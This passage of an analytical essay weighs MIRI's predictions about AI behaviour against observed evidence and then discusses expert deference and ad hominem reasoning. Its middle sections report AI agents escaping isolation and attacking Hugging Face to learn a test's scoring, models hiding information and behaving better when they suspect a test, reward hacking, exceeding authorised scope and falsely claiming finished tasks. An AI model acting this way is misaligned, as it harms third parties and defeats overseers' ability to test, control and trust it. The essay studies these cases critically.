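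But developers can learn more from a model than whether it passed. If the fifth model tries to deceive its operators and the developers work out which part of its training caused this, they can change the training and check whether the next model still does it. After several rounds they might have a tested explanation of why models deceive people, which is a much better basis for predicting how the next model will behave than a list of passes. This would take years of slow progress, models that sometimes fail in ways people can see, and tools for finding out why. A five-year crossing would provide only the slow progress.

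## How have MIRI's predictions about the behaviour of AI systems held up?

Some AI models already fail in visible ways, and developers who hope to learn from such failures can study them. The same models can be used to check MIRI's predictions, made over two decades, about how advanced AI would behave. Those predictions bear on the critique more directly than MIRI's forecasts of dates or methods, because claims 2 and 3 are about behaviour.

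As with the Olympiad bet, an observation supports MIRI's view only if that view made it more likely than the opposing view did. Even an alarming observation supports neither view if both sides expected it. MIRI rarely attached numbers to its predictions about AI behaviour, so the comparison has to rely on what each side wrote.

### Understanding values and holding them

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a genie that grants wishes literally. A man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, and he cared about many other things he never thought to mention. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic"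 as fictional depictions of AI go.

GPT-4 does not behave like the broom in MIRI's Sorcerer's Apprentice example. If you tell it that Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, it gives sensible advice. Some critics concluded from this that MIRI had been wrong about something basic. MIRI researchers replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand what humans want, and had doubted only that it would care.

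Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought this exchange missed the distinction between understanding human values and specifying them (*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023). An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, developers need a function they can query that openly reports how good any outcome is. Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought understanding would be the problem. But he says MIRI treated specification as hard, and that GPT-4 comes close to achieving it, because it answers questions about whether an outcome is good or bad about as reliably as an average person. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concludes only that specification, one of MIRI's two difficulties, has turned out to be less difficult than MIRI thought, so alignment should now look somewhat easier.

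The early texts largely support his history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk, he said the critical work was on two parts of an AI system, the part that learns the objective and the part that pursues it. He traced the broom's trouble to an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about.

The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda also supports MIRI's reply. It warns, using the same comparison to evolution that MIRI uses today, that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. The agenda also doesn't treat learning values as hopeless. A program can learn from examples to pick out cats in pictures, even though nobody can write a rule for doing so, and MIRI thought a program might learn human intentions the same way.

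Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the best-known statement of this position in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013). He expected a superintelligence to keep acting on its programmers' imperfect instructions "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". So MIRI did predict, ten years before GPT-4, that a system could understand human values without holding them. Barnett points out, however, that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about its instructions and carries them out exactly, ignoring only what the programmer meant by them. That is a failure of specification, the problem Barnett thinks has become less difficult.

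Yudkowsky rejected this reading in a comment, writing that he had "never since 1996 thought that it would be hard" to get a superintelligence to model such things accurately. He explained that the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, and they have no reliable way to put anything there. Getting it into the system's knowledge is much easier, he said, because a system does worse when its beliefs are false but not when its preferences are strange.

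Soares added that choosing something worth optimising was less than a fifth of the problem. Within that fifth, he thought the hard part was finding goals that stay good when a very capable system pursues them as far as it can, rather than working out whom to call for Alice. Suppose a model judges plans just as people would, except that it ranks one disastrous plan in every million above all the good ones. A system that compares ten plans will encounter one of these about once in 100,000 attempts, but a system that searches ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

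Barnett expected this answer and thinks it raises the standard. The 2007 essay was about capturing the judgements an ordinary person would make, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for an AI that didn't kill literally everyone. This is a fair complaint about the essay. But even a modest goal can require a very accurate function if the system searches hard enough, so MIRI doesn't contradict itself by asking for both.

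Barnett's argument is strongest on timing. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in science generally. If language ability had arrived just before superintelligence, as Barnett suspects MIRI assumed, developers would have had no time to use it for alignment. It arrived years earlier, which favours MIRI's critics.

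Whether models hold the values they can describe is still unresolved. Barnett himself says that he is uncertain how hard it is to make an AI care about those values, and that strong evidence is lacking. MIRI has not changed its position. In September 2026 Bensinger told the Los Angeles Times (*Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026) that developers know what data they put into AI systems but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after".

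*JDP Reviews IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the harsher charge that MIRI's thinkers "gambled everything on a vast space of minds that doesn't actually exist in practice". MIRI did argue that possible minds vary enormously and that human-like ones are a tiny fraction of them. The models that companies have trained all learned from human writing, and as Collier argued, most of their misbehaviour is easy to understand in human terms. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had never meant anything by the phrase beyond what the book says. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the range of possible minds is weak evidence about which ones training produces. The systems trained so far at least talk much more like people than a reader of MIRI's early writing would expect.

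### Theorems about rational choice

MIRI also had a more mathematical reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals relentlessly. Garfinkel notes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's 2016 introduction to AI risk used a "coherence argument" as its foundation. Such arguments start from theorems about consistent preferences, especially one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

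Their theorem concerns an agent that chooses between gambles. It assumes that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle. It also assumes that tiny changes in probability don't overturn a firm preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order alone. If all this holds, there is a utility function u such that

the agent prefers A to B exactly when E[u(A)] > E[u(B)]

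The agent then behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of u.

An agent that breaks the rules can give up resources and get nothing in return. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes, then after three swaps it has its original item back and is three pence poorer. Yudkowsky reasoned that a sufficiently advanced AI would not waste resources in ways that people could spot, so it would look to them like a maximiser. The argument supports claim 3 because a maximiser of almost any u has reason to gather resources and to stop people changing its goal.

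Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theorem rules out no behaviour at all. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot twitches throughout, and 0 to every other history. Anyone can build a function like this for any behaviour, including that of a system that lets people switch it off. To predict that an AI will seize resources, Yudkowsky must also assume that its utility depends on fairly simple facts about the world, such as how much of something exists, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

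Richard Ngo raised a related difficulty in 2019 about what counts as an outcome. A woman might pay to travel from one city to a second, then to a third, then home again. If outcomes are only the places where people end up, she has wasted her money, and sensible people break the rules all the time. If outcomes include the journey, she may simply enjoy train travel, and nobody can be shown to break the rules.

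In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach very high capability if organised as many separate services, each doing a limited task. A group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. If one committee member ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, though each member's ranking is consistent.

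Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gave the best reply in 2021. She argued that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't prove that a system will reach it. A system that keeps losing money by trading in circles has a reason to stop, but only if it already cares about money or something else in the world. The twitching robot has no such reason to change, so the pressure strengthens existing goals but doesn't create them.

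MIRI still says that superintelligence is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior", but it no longer needs the theorem to support this claim. It can argue instead from the commercial demand for AI that finishes long and difficult projects. Companies have since built agents that work on a task for hours. This fits MIRI's expectation, but it doesn't favour MIRI's view over Shah's, since Shah had also allowed that people might build goal-directed systems because they are useful.

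The critics won the dispute over coherence arguments by argument rather than experiment. Garfinkel thinks their critique is strong and that, if it is valid, Yudkowsky greatly overrated an argument for AI risk. By 2022 Garfinkel knew of at least one prominent researcher whom the critique had convinced, and people rarely made coherence arguments any more. The mistake matters because Yudkowsky had presented the argument to newcomers as a foundation and knew more than enough mathematics to find the gap.

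### Cheating, concealment and seeking resources

Claim 3 rests on the idea that some strategies help with almost any goal. MIRI's 2017 agenda described a hypothetical system that, to cure cancer, steals resources, fills the natural world with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to test treatments on. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but the goal they gave it left out most of what they meant by "bad".

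The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses Yudkowsky and others of retreating from predicting that AI would develop malign intentions to insisting that its intentions don't matter. His old writing doesn't support this. In his 2008 essay on global risk he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and explained that it could use your atoms for something else. The Hinternet's better point is that whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do. A system that wants something should keep pursuing it in situations unlike its training, whereas one that has only learned habits may not.

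MIRI's opponents made different predictions. Barak predicted a gradual series of real but survivable harms. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2023 that language models could only talk to people, so they could do great harm only through people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith writes that he failed to foresee how soon the models would write and run code by themselves. He still expects a very advanced AI to see that peaceful coexistence serves it better than killing everyone. He also notes that in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario an AI reached the physical world by persuading a person to help it, so on this point Smith and Yudkowsky had imagined much the same thing.

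Other opponents complained that MIRI had offered hardly any evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work in AI, found almost no empirical support in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A forum user replied that it was silly to demand experiments from someone arguing about what a future technology would logically imply, and that when researchers did demonstrate bad behaviour by AI systems, people dismissed it as artificial.

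By then researchers had run at least one careful experiment on concealment. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of "covert actions", such as a model secretly withholding information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting, then evaluated the models on 26 kinds of test absent from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

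The researchers could not rule out that part of this improvement came from models recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. Making a model more aware of this reduced its covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. MIRI described the same problem in its example of a candidate for high office who knows that voters are watching. The finding makes a low failure rate in tests less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the models had a secret aim, since a model can learn to behave well in tests in the same way it learns to use a formal tone in cover letters.

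The incidents of 2026 happened outside artificial settings or spread beyond them. In a review of the year, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien date the first escapes at OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

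Nobody had asked for any of this, and the agents used other people's computers as a means to their own end, as MIRI's theory predicts. But that end was a score, and machine-learning researchers have long known that systems pursue scores in ways their designers didn't intend. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program for a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. The agents' pursuit of a score therefore doesn't support either side.

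The scale of the incident is harder for MIRI's opponents to explain. Hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company, which should surprise someone who expected small, clumsy failures more than someone who had read MIRI, though MIRI gave no probability for anything like it happening before superintelligence. The incident is therefore modest evidence for MIRI's view. A reader who began with a 20 per cent chance that MIRI was right about what training produces, and who thought the incident twice as likely on MIRI's view as on the alternative, should move to 33 per cent.

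Some details fit MIRI's predictions less well. Around 500 of the agents didn't join, so the swarm wasn't acting as a single maximiser, although some of them may never have had the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the swarms investigated their own mortality and that some agents sacrificed themselves for others. Both behaviours give MIRI's theory little support, because it fits them equally well. Under the theory, staying in operation helps an agent reach its goal, but an agent can give itself up if others share that goal.

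*Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. So the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event, but nobody can calculate the rate of such incidents without knowing how many tasks the models carried out in total.

At the end of September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Barak's gradual picture predicts something like this, with developers noticing a bad tendency and holding the model back before it does worse. MIRI would point out that the tendency was still there after a summer in which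 OpenAI had strong reason to remove it.

### Successful repairs and ordinary good behaviour

Developers may also be able to correct these problems. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems set to do research had mitigated all ten failures they were given as targets. MIRI rejects the plan of having AI do alignment research, but this result suggests that AI can do a useful part of the work while people check it.

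Ten successes out of ten are too few to establish a success rate close to 100 per cent. If the failures were a random sample of those that matter, the result would rule out only success rates below about 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Somebody had also already identified these failures. MIRI worries most about failures that don't show up until a system is powerful, which nobody can choose as targets in advance.

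Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Outsiders need to check a developer's verdict on its own product, but the verdict still has some value because Anthropic knows more about the model than anyone else does. The rating also covers only one present-day model, and MIRI doesn't claim that present-day models are about to kill everyone, so a reader can fully accept the rating and still believe claims 3 and 4.

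Ordinary use provides much more data. Open hostility is very rare in ChatGPT, as Collier observed. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week and one conversation in ten million turned hostile, there would be 70 hostile conversations a week, enough for regular news stories, though almost no user would ever see one. This rarity is evidence against the view that deep learning would produce constantly hostile machines. It is only weak evidence against MIRI's theory, which allows for long periods of good behaviour from systems that gain nothing by misbehaving.

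If claim 2 is right, unchosen goals should sometimes show up in systems too weak or too careless to hide them. The more people use such systems without seeing signs of strange goals, the less likely it is that those goals are both common and strong. Users do see flattery, cheating and false claims to have finished a task, which are more familiar failures.

### How the authors judged their book a year later

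Yudkowsky and Soares published their review, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer", on 16 September 2026, exactly a year after the book came out. They write that AI agents first became useful to ordinary programmers, then reached the hacking ability of a national government, and then began breaking loose. They complain that at the end of July OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" about the summer's events, and they add that METR's findings in August showed things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

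Soares connected these events to the book more explicitly in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), whose title means "If I am right, there will be no survivors". He saw the recent escapes and attacks as signs of what he had been describing. He said that AI systems learn tendencies more than they follow instructions. Companies train them to solve hundreds of millions of hard problems, he said, and the systems absorb whatever helps, including cheating and accumulating resources. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but won't make the potion of immortality work.

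The authors haven't changed their conclusion, though Soares now puts it a little more softly than the title does. In the interview he compared the claim to saying that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but common sense suggests stopping it before arguing about the odds. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, also from September 2026, he calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

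Their judgement of their own book is weak evidence that it was right. The summer's events match Soares's account of how training shapes AI, but an author looking back can always choose events that match. It would have been stronger evidence if they had said in 2025 what they expected to see within a year and what would have surprised them. The book's main story, about a fictional AI called Sable, isn't such a forecast either. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, points out that Sable has abilities today's most powerful models lack, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. That difference matters because investigators can read some of what a model was thinking when it reasons in words.

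The events did impress people who had found the book unconvincing. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had been "distinctly underwhelmed" by it and, until the summer, had come to prefer more moderate views. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's old opponent on the speed of takeoff, also sounds more alarmed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 per cent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. But Mowshowitz finds that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same dangers as he might have a decade ago, so he has become more worried without adopting MIRI's theory.

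### Why today's systems cannot settle claims 3 and 4

Claims 3 and 4 are about AI that could overpower humanity, and no system studied so far can do that. Soares told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If he is right, both MIRI and people who think alignment is going well should expect today's systems to behave well, so their good behaviour is little evidence for one view over the other.

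As evidence, bad behaviour has the same limitation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to understand how a program would score them. MIRI would say that a far more capable system with the same aim would take control of the scoring and prevent anyone from ever taking it back. A critic would say that the agents had that aim only because of the test and would have lost it when the test ended. The agents' actions during the test fit both accounts, and the agents had no chance of keeping permanent control of anything.

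MIRI's defenders sometimes argue that its theory shouldn't have to predict much about the years before superintelligence. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci correctly guessed that people would fly because birds could, and that his guess didn't depend on any design. This is a good defence of predicting an outcome without the steps that lead to it. But Leonardo could point to birds, and MIRI's nearest equivalent is the human species, which grew powerful enough to override evolution's "intentions". Humans are a single case, produced by a process quite unlike today's training. MIRI also says how likely the companies are to fail, whereas Leonardo's guess didn't cover which machine would fly or how likely any particular attempt was to succeed.

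Experiments can still test parts of these claims. Claim 4 assumes that a system's behaviour changes when it gains new options, and researchers can study smaller changes of that kind. Apollo Research and OpenAI did so by altering whether models thought they were in a test. If models behaved the same regardless of who they thought was watching, and continued to do so as they gained capability and freedom to act, developers would have some reason to trust them one step further. At present their behaviour does change, which supports MIRI's warning about relying on tests but can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

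### The predictions side by side

| What MIRI wrote | What its opponents expected | What people have seen | Which side this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2007: human wishes are too complex to state safely. From 2013: an AI may understand values without holding them. | A clever enough AI would see what people meant. | Language models judge everyday cases about as well as people do, years before superintelligence. Nobody knows whether they hold the values they describe. | The critics, on how early and openly AI could describe human values. Neither, on whether it holds them. |
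| 2016: advanced AI will look like a consistent maximiser, because inconsistent agents waste resources. | Shah and Ngo: the theorems don't imply this. Drexler: capable AI may be many limited services. | Companies built agents that pursue long tasks, because customers want them. | The critics, on the theorems. Neither, on whether AI will pursue goals. |
| 2008 and 2017: an AI needs no malice to take resources or harm people in pursuit of its goal. | Barak: gradual, visible and survivable harms. Smith, in 2023: harm only through talking to people. | Some models hid information from testers. In July 2026 about 700 agents attacked an outside company to learn how a test scored them. | MIRI, modestly. Cheating for a score surprised neither side, but the scale fits MIRI's view better. |
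| 2024 and 2025: good behaviour in weak systems says little about strong ones. | Developers will find bad tendencies and fix them as AI improves. | Training cut covert actions sharply, but models behaved better when they suspected a test. Automated researchers mitigated ten out of ten known failures. | The critics, on known failures. MIRI, on how far to trust tests. Neither, on superintelligence. |

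## Does a good argument make the arguer's record irrelevant?

Evidence from today's AI systems can't settle claims 3 and 4, so readers have to judge them largely by argument. Some people think this makes MIRI's record irrelevant, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it. Yudkowsky defended a version of this view in 2007, but with conditions that limit how far it protects MIRI from being judged on its record.

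### Why an argument can replace its author

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) begins with a man called Arthur, who hears equally surprising claims about rocks from a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither offers reasons. Arthur gives the geologist's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the boy's a 10 per cent chance. Two other people then make surprising claims about physics. One explains his claim in detail, with references, and Arthur gives it a 90 per cent chance. The other offers a weak argument full of leaps, and Arthur gives his claim a 10 per cent chance.

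The two cases differ once Arthur learns more. If the geologist and the boy both go on to make equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist keeps a small advantage at most. If the two people talking about physics have the same credentials, the one with the better argument is still far more believable. Knowing who is speaking therefore doesn't replace hearing the argument, and it adds little once someone fully knows the argument.

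Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is night doesn't change it. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on screens off the time of day.

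He thinks truth and expert opinion are linked in a similar chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts notice these arguments and change their minds. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists somewhere, but a reader who already knows how good the argument is doesn't need the sign. In symbols,

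P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation holds only if the reader can follow every step, since otherwise a technical argument is only "impressive noises". The speaker must also have disclosed everything the argument rests on, including whatever he took on trust from other people.

Yudkowsky grants that people can never fully meet these conditions. A better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered won't reveal what he missed. Judging the strength of a step in an argument may also take intuition that only decades of work can provide. He therefore thinks people should believe the physicist E. T. Jaynes over him when both make the same claim about Bayesian probability, but only slightly more. He adds that, because "algebra trumps authority", he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

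Both exceptions matter for MIRI. Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book didn't tell readers about existing alignment methods, so someone who reads only the book is missing relevant evidence. Readers can fix that by reading the critics. The lack of trained intuition is harder to fix, because MIRI's researchers have little experience of training neural networks and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

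The principle also takes something away from MIRI. If a complete argument makes failed forecasts irrelevant, it makes MIRI's long experience irrelevant too.

### Good arguments and convincing ones

The equation is about how good an argument is, but a reader often knows only how good it seems. How good it seems depends partly on the speaker's skill at making a case, so information about the speaker is still relevant.

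Another of Yudkowsky's examples helps show how. If you roll two dice, knowing the first number doesn't help you guess the second. But if you know that they add up to 7 and then learn that the first is 6, you can work out that the second is 1. Similarly, a reader may find an argument convincing because its conclusion is true or because the speaker is persuasive. If she then learns that the speaker can make almost anything convincing, she should be less sure that the conclusion is true.

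Suppose she gives a claim a 30 per cent chance before hearing the case for it, and suppose true claims get a convincing case 80 per cent of the time. Let f be how often this speaker makes a false claim look convincing. After hearing a convincing case, she should put the chance that the claim is true at

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × f)

The answer is 77 per cent if f is 10 per cent, but only 41 per cent if f is 50 per cent. The same argument should therefore change her view a lot or only a little, depending on who made it.

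The gap narrows as she gets better at checking. Suppose she never rejects a sound argument and spots the flaw in nine out of ten bad ones. She would then be 97 per cent confident in an argument that passed her check if it came from the more reliable speaker, and 87 per cent confident if it came from the less reliable one. If she could spot every flaw, the difference would disappear and she would no longer need the speaker's record. These numbers are invented, but they show that the less a reader can check an argument herself, the more she needs the record.

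They also show which parts of MIRI's record matter here. The failure of its private research is almost no evidence about f, and a forecast made without an argument is only slightly better evidence. The most relevant evidence is a convincing argument that turned out to be wrong. MIRI's record includes at least one, the coherence argument, in which Rohin Shah and others found a gap. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a good reason for a reader who finds MIRI's case convincing to look for published objections before trusting that impression.

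### When it is a fallacy to attack the speaker

Logic textbooks count attacks on the speaker, known as *ad hominem* arguments, as fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes three kinds. Someone might reject Thompson's plan for the wetlands because she once hunted without a licence, a factory owner's study of pollution because its results suit him, or a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does. The plan, study or advice could still be good.

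Testimony differs from argument. A witness who says that a car was red offers no argument to examine, so a lawyer may fairly ask about her eyesight and honesty. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* draws this contrast, and *Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* says that in cases of testimony "the person is the evidence".

*Attacking Character* (Battaly, 2010) examines what a fair attack on a speaker can establish. If a doctor reached a diagnosis dogmatically, people shouldn't believe it "solely on her say-so". But they can't conclude that the diagnosis is false, and they should still judge any argument she gives on its merits. Battaly also thinks that a speaker's intellectual faults, such as poor reasoning or ignoring alternatives, often bear more directly on what she says than her moral faults do, since a cruel doctor may still be excellent at diagnosis.

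By this standard, MIRI's critics may fairly bring up failed forecasts and the fact that Yudkowsky hasn't publicly explained why he changed his mind about neural networks. They can't fairly argue that his misjudging neural networks in 2008 makes claim 2 false. Joshua Achiam's reported advice to dismiss Yudkowsky as a thinker could be reasonable when deciding whose word to take, but using it to rebut the five claims would be a fallacy.

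Douglas Walton, a leading writer on fallacies, thought a speaker's character was relevant when people were deciding what to do but not when they were inquiring into what is true. On his view, MIRI's record could count when governments debate the halt in claim 5, but not when researchers debate claims 2 to 4. Battaly objects that inquiry also consists of actions, such as looking for evidence and considering objections, which people can do badly. She is right about this case, because anyone who accepts claim 4 without being able to check it is relying on MIRI to have considered the objections properly.

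A related mistake, the genetic fallacy, is to treat a belief's origin as settling whether the belief is true. The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* accepts that an origin can be a very good reason to believe or doubt something, but denies that it is a reason why the belief is true. If, as some suspect, Yudkowsky reached his conclusion early and later found new reasons for it, his continued confidence is poor evidence, because he would have been confident anyway. But whether anyone can read a neural network's goals doesn't depend on when he became interested in the question.

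Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, judge an argument by how probable it makes its conclusion, rather than sorting arguments into fallacies and sound ones. Two arguments of the same form can therefore differ greatly in strength. For example, "Yudkowsky's forecasts of AI progress were often wrong, so his next one is less reliable" is a fairly strong argument, while "MIRI's research failed, so it is wrong about what OpenAI says it is building" has the same form but is very weak.

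Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who have noticed that it is irrelevant. A reader who has heard that Yudkowsky is a crank, or a genius, may therefore do better to read his arguments before reading more about him.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

A reader who can't check an argument may still be able to choose sensibly between the people making it and the people opposing it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

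The arguments can help a novice even when she can't judge their content. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, she may infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against confusing this with quickness or polish, which people can acquire by practising debate. By this test, Shah did better than Yudkowsky over coherence arguments. The dispute over claim 4 gives her less evidence, because at least one exchange about it ended with each side reporting a different intuition.

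Counting experts is less reliable than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They may be as reliable as he is, but they add nothing to his word. Let H be a claim that experts X and Y both believe. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

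If X is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, learning that X believes H multiplies the odds of H by 4. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same belief independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, for a sixteenfold increase in total. If Y would have followed X whether or not H was true, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds.

When people came to fear AI by reading Yudkowsky's essays, their agreement with him adds little evidence that he is right, unless they would have noticed if he was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton's agreement is stronger evidence to the extent that he reached it from his own work on neural networks. The same rule applies to colleagues at an AI company who picked up their optimism from one another.

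Interests can also distort the conclusions of even sincere experts. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Employees of AI companies often have money at stake in claims 2 to 5, while MIRI depends on donors who take its warnings seriously.

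Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can judge them without already knowing the right answers in the expert's field, because questions that only experts can answer today may be easy for anyone to answer later. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning astronomy, that the person has real expertise. Success is especially impressive when there were many possible answers, as there were for the engineers who had to choose a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon.

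This method can't test MIRI's most important claims in time. If claims 3 and 4 are true, nobody will be alive to assess MIRI's record after a superintelligence has confirmed them. A novice has to rely on MIRI's record on other questions, which is more informative the more closely those questions resemble the claims. A prediction about how an AI system would behave when it had a chance to cheat is much more useful than Yudkowsky's prediction about the Higgs boson.

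Even telling people to read the arguments can be poor advice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle such disputes by assessing the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a significant edge. That is a good reason not to second-guess experts about how today's models work, but a weaker one when the subject is superintelligence, because nobody has had training in dealing with it.

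### Doubting one's own judgement

A record can also give people a reason to doubt themselves. Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how well someone is reasoning, rather than about the subject itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains the idea with a pilot called Aisha, who correctly calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet it seems reckless for her to fly on.

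Philosophers disagree about what Aisha should believe. Some say she should stay confident, because her instruments do show that she has enough fuel. Others say she should be confident about the fuel while thinking that her confidence is probably unjustified. One objection to this second answer is that if she followed it on many flights, she could use her own conclusions to "prove" that she always calculates correctly. Still others think she should become less confident. They usually add that she can't argue, "My calculation is right, so I can't be hypoxic," because the calculation is what she has reason to doubt.

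MIRI's failed forecasts give Yudkowsky and Soares the same kind of reason to doubt their own judgement, and they can't restore their confidence by pointing out that their arguments still seem sound to them. But not everyone has this reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Christensen's point that someone on the ground who looks at the same instruments has no reason to worry about Aisha's oxygen. A reader who can check MIRI's reasoning is like that person, while a reader who takes MIRI's word is more like someone who only hears Aisha say over the radio that she has enough fuel.

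The risk of hypoxia also wouldn't give Aisha a reason to think her tank is empty, because it would have cast the same doubt on the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a poor record can make MIRI's confidence less informative without being evidence that AI is safe.

Readers have reason to doubt their own judgement too. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another, for example by explaining Noah's Flood as a memory of either the fall of Atlantis or a change in the Earth's orbit.

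Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he now accepts what the professors say and ignores anyone who argues otherwise. In the earlier formula, this is the case where f is 80 per cent, meaning false claims look convincing as often as true ones. A reader who starts out thinking a claim is 30 per cent likely to be true should then stay at 30 per cent, however good the argument sounds. Alexander thinks that most people, most of the time, are wrong to act on an argument just because they can't refute it, since anyone clever enough could talk them into anything.

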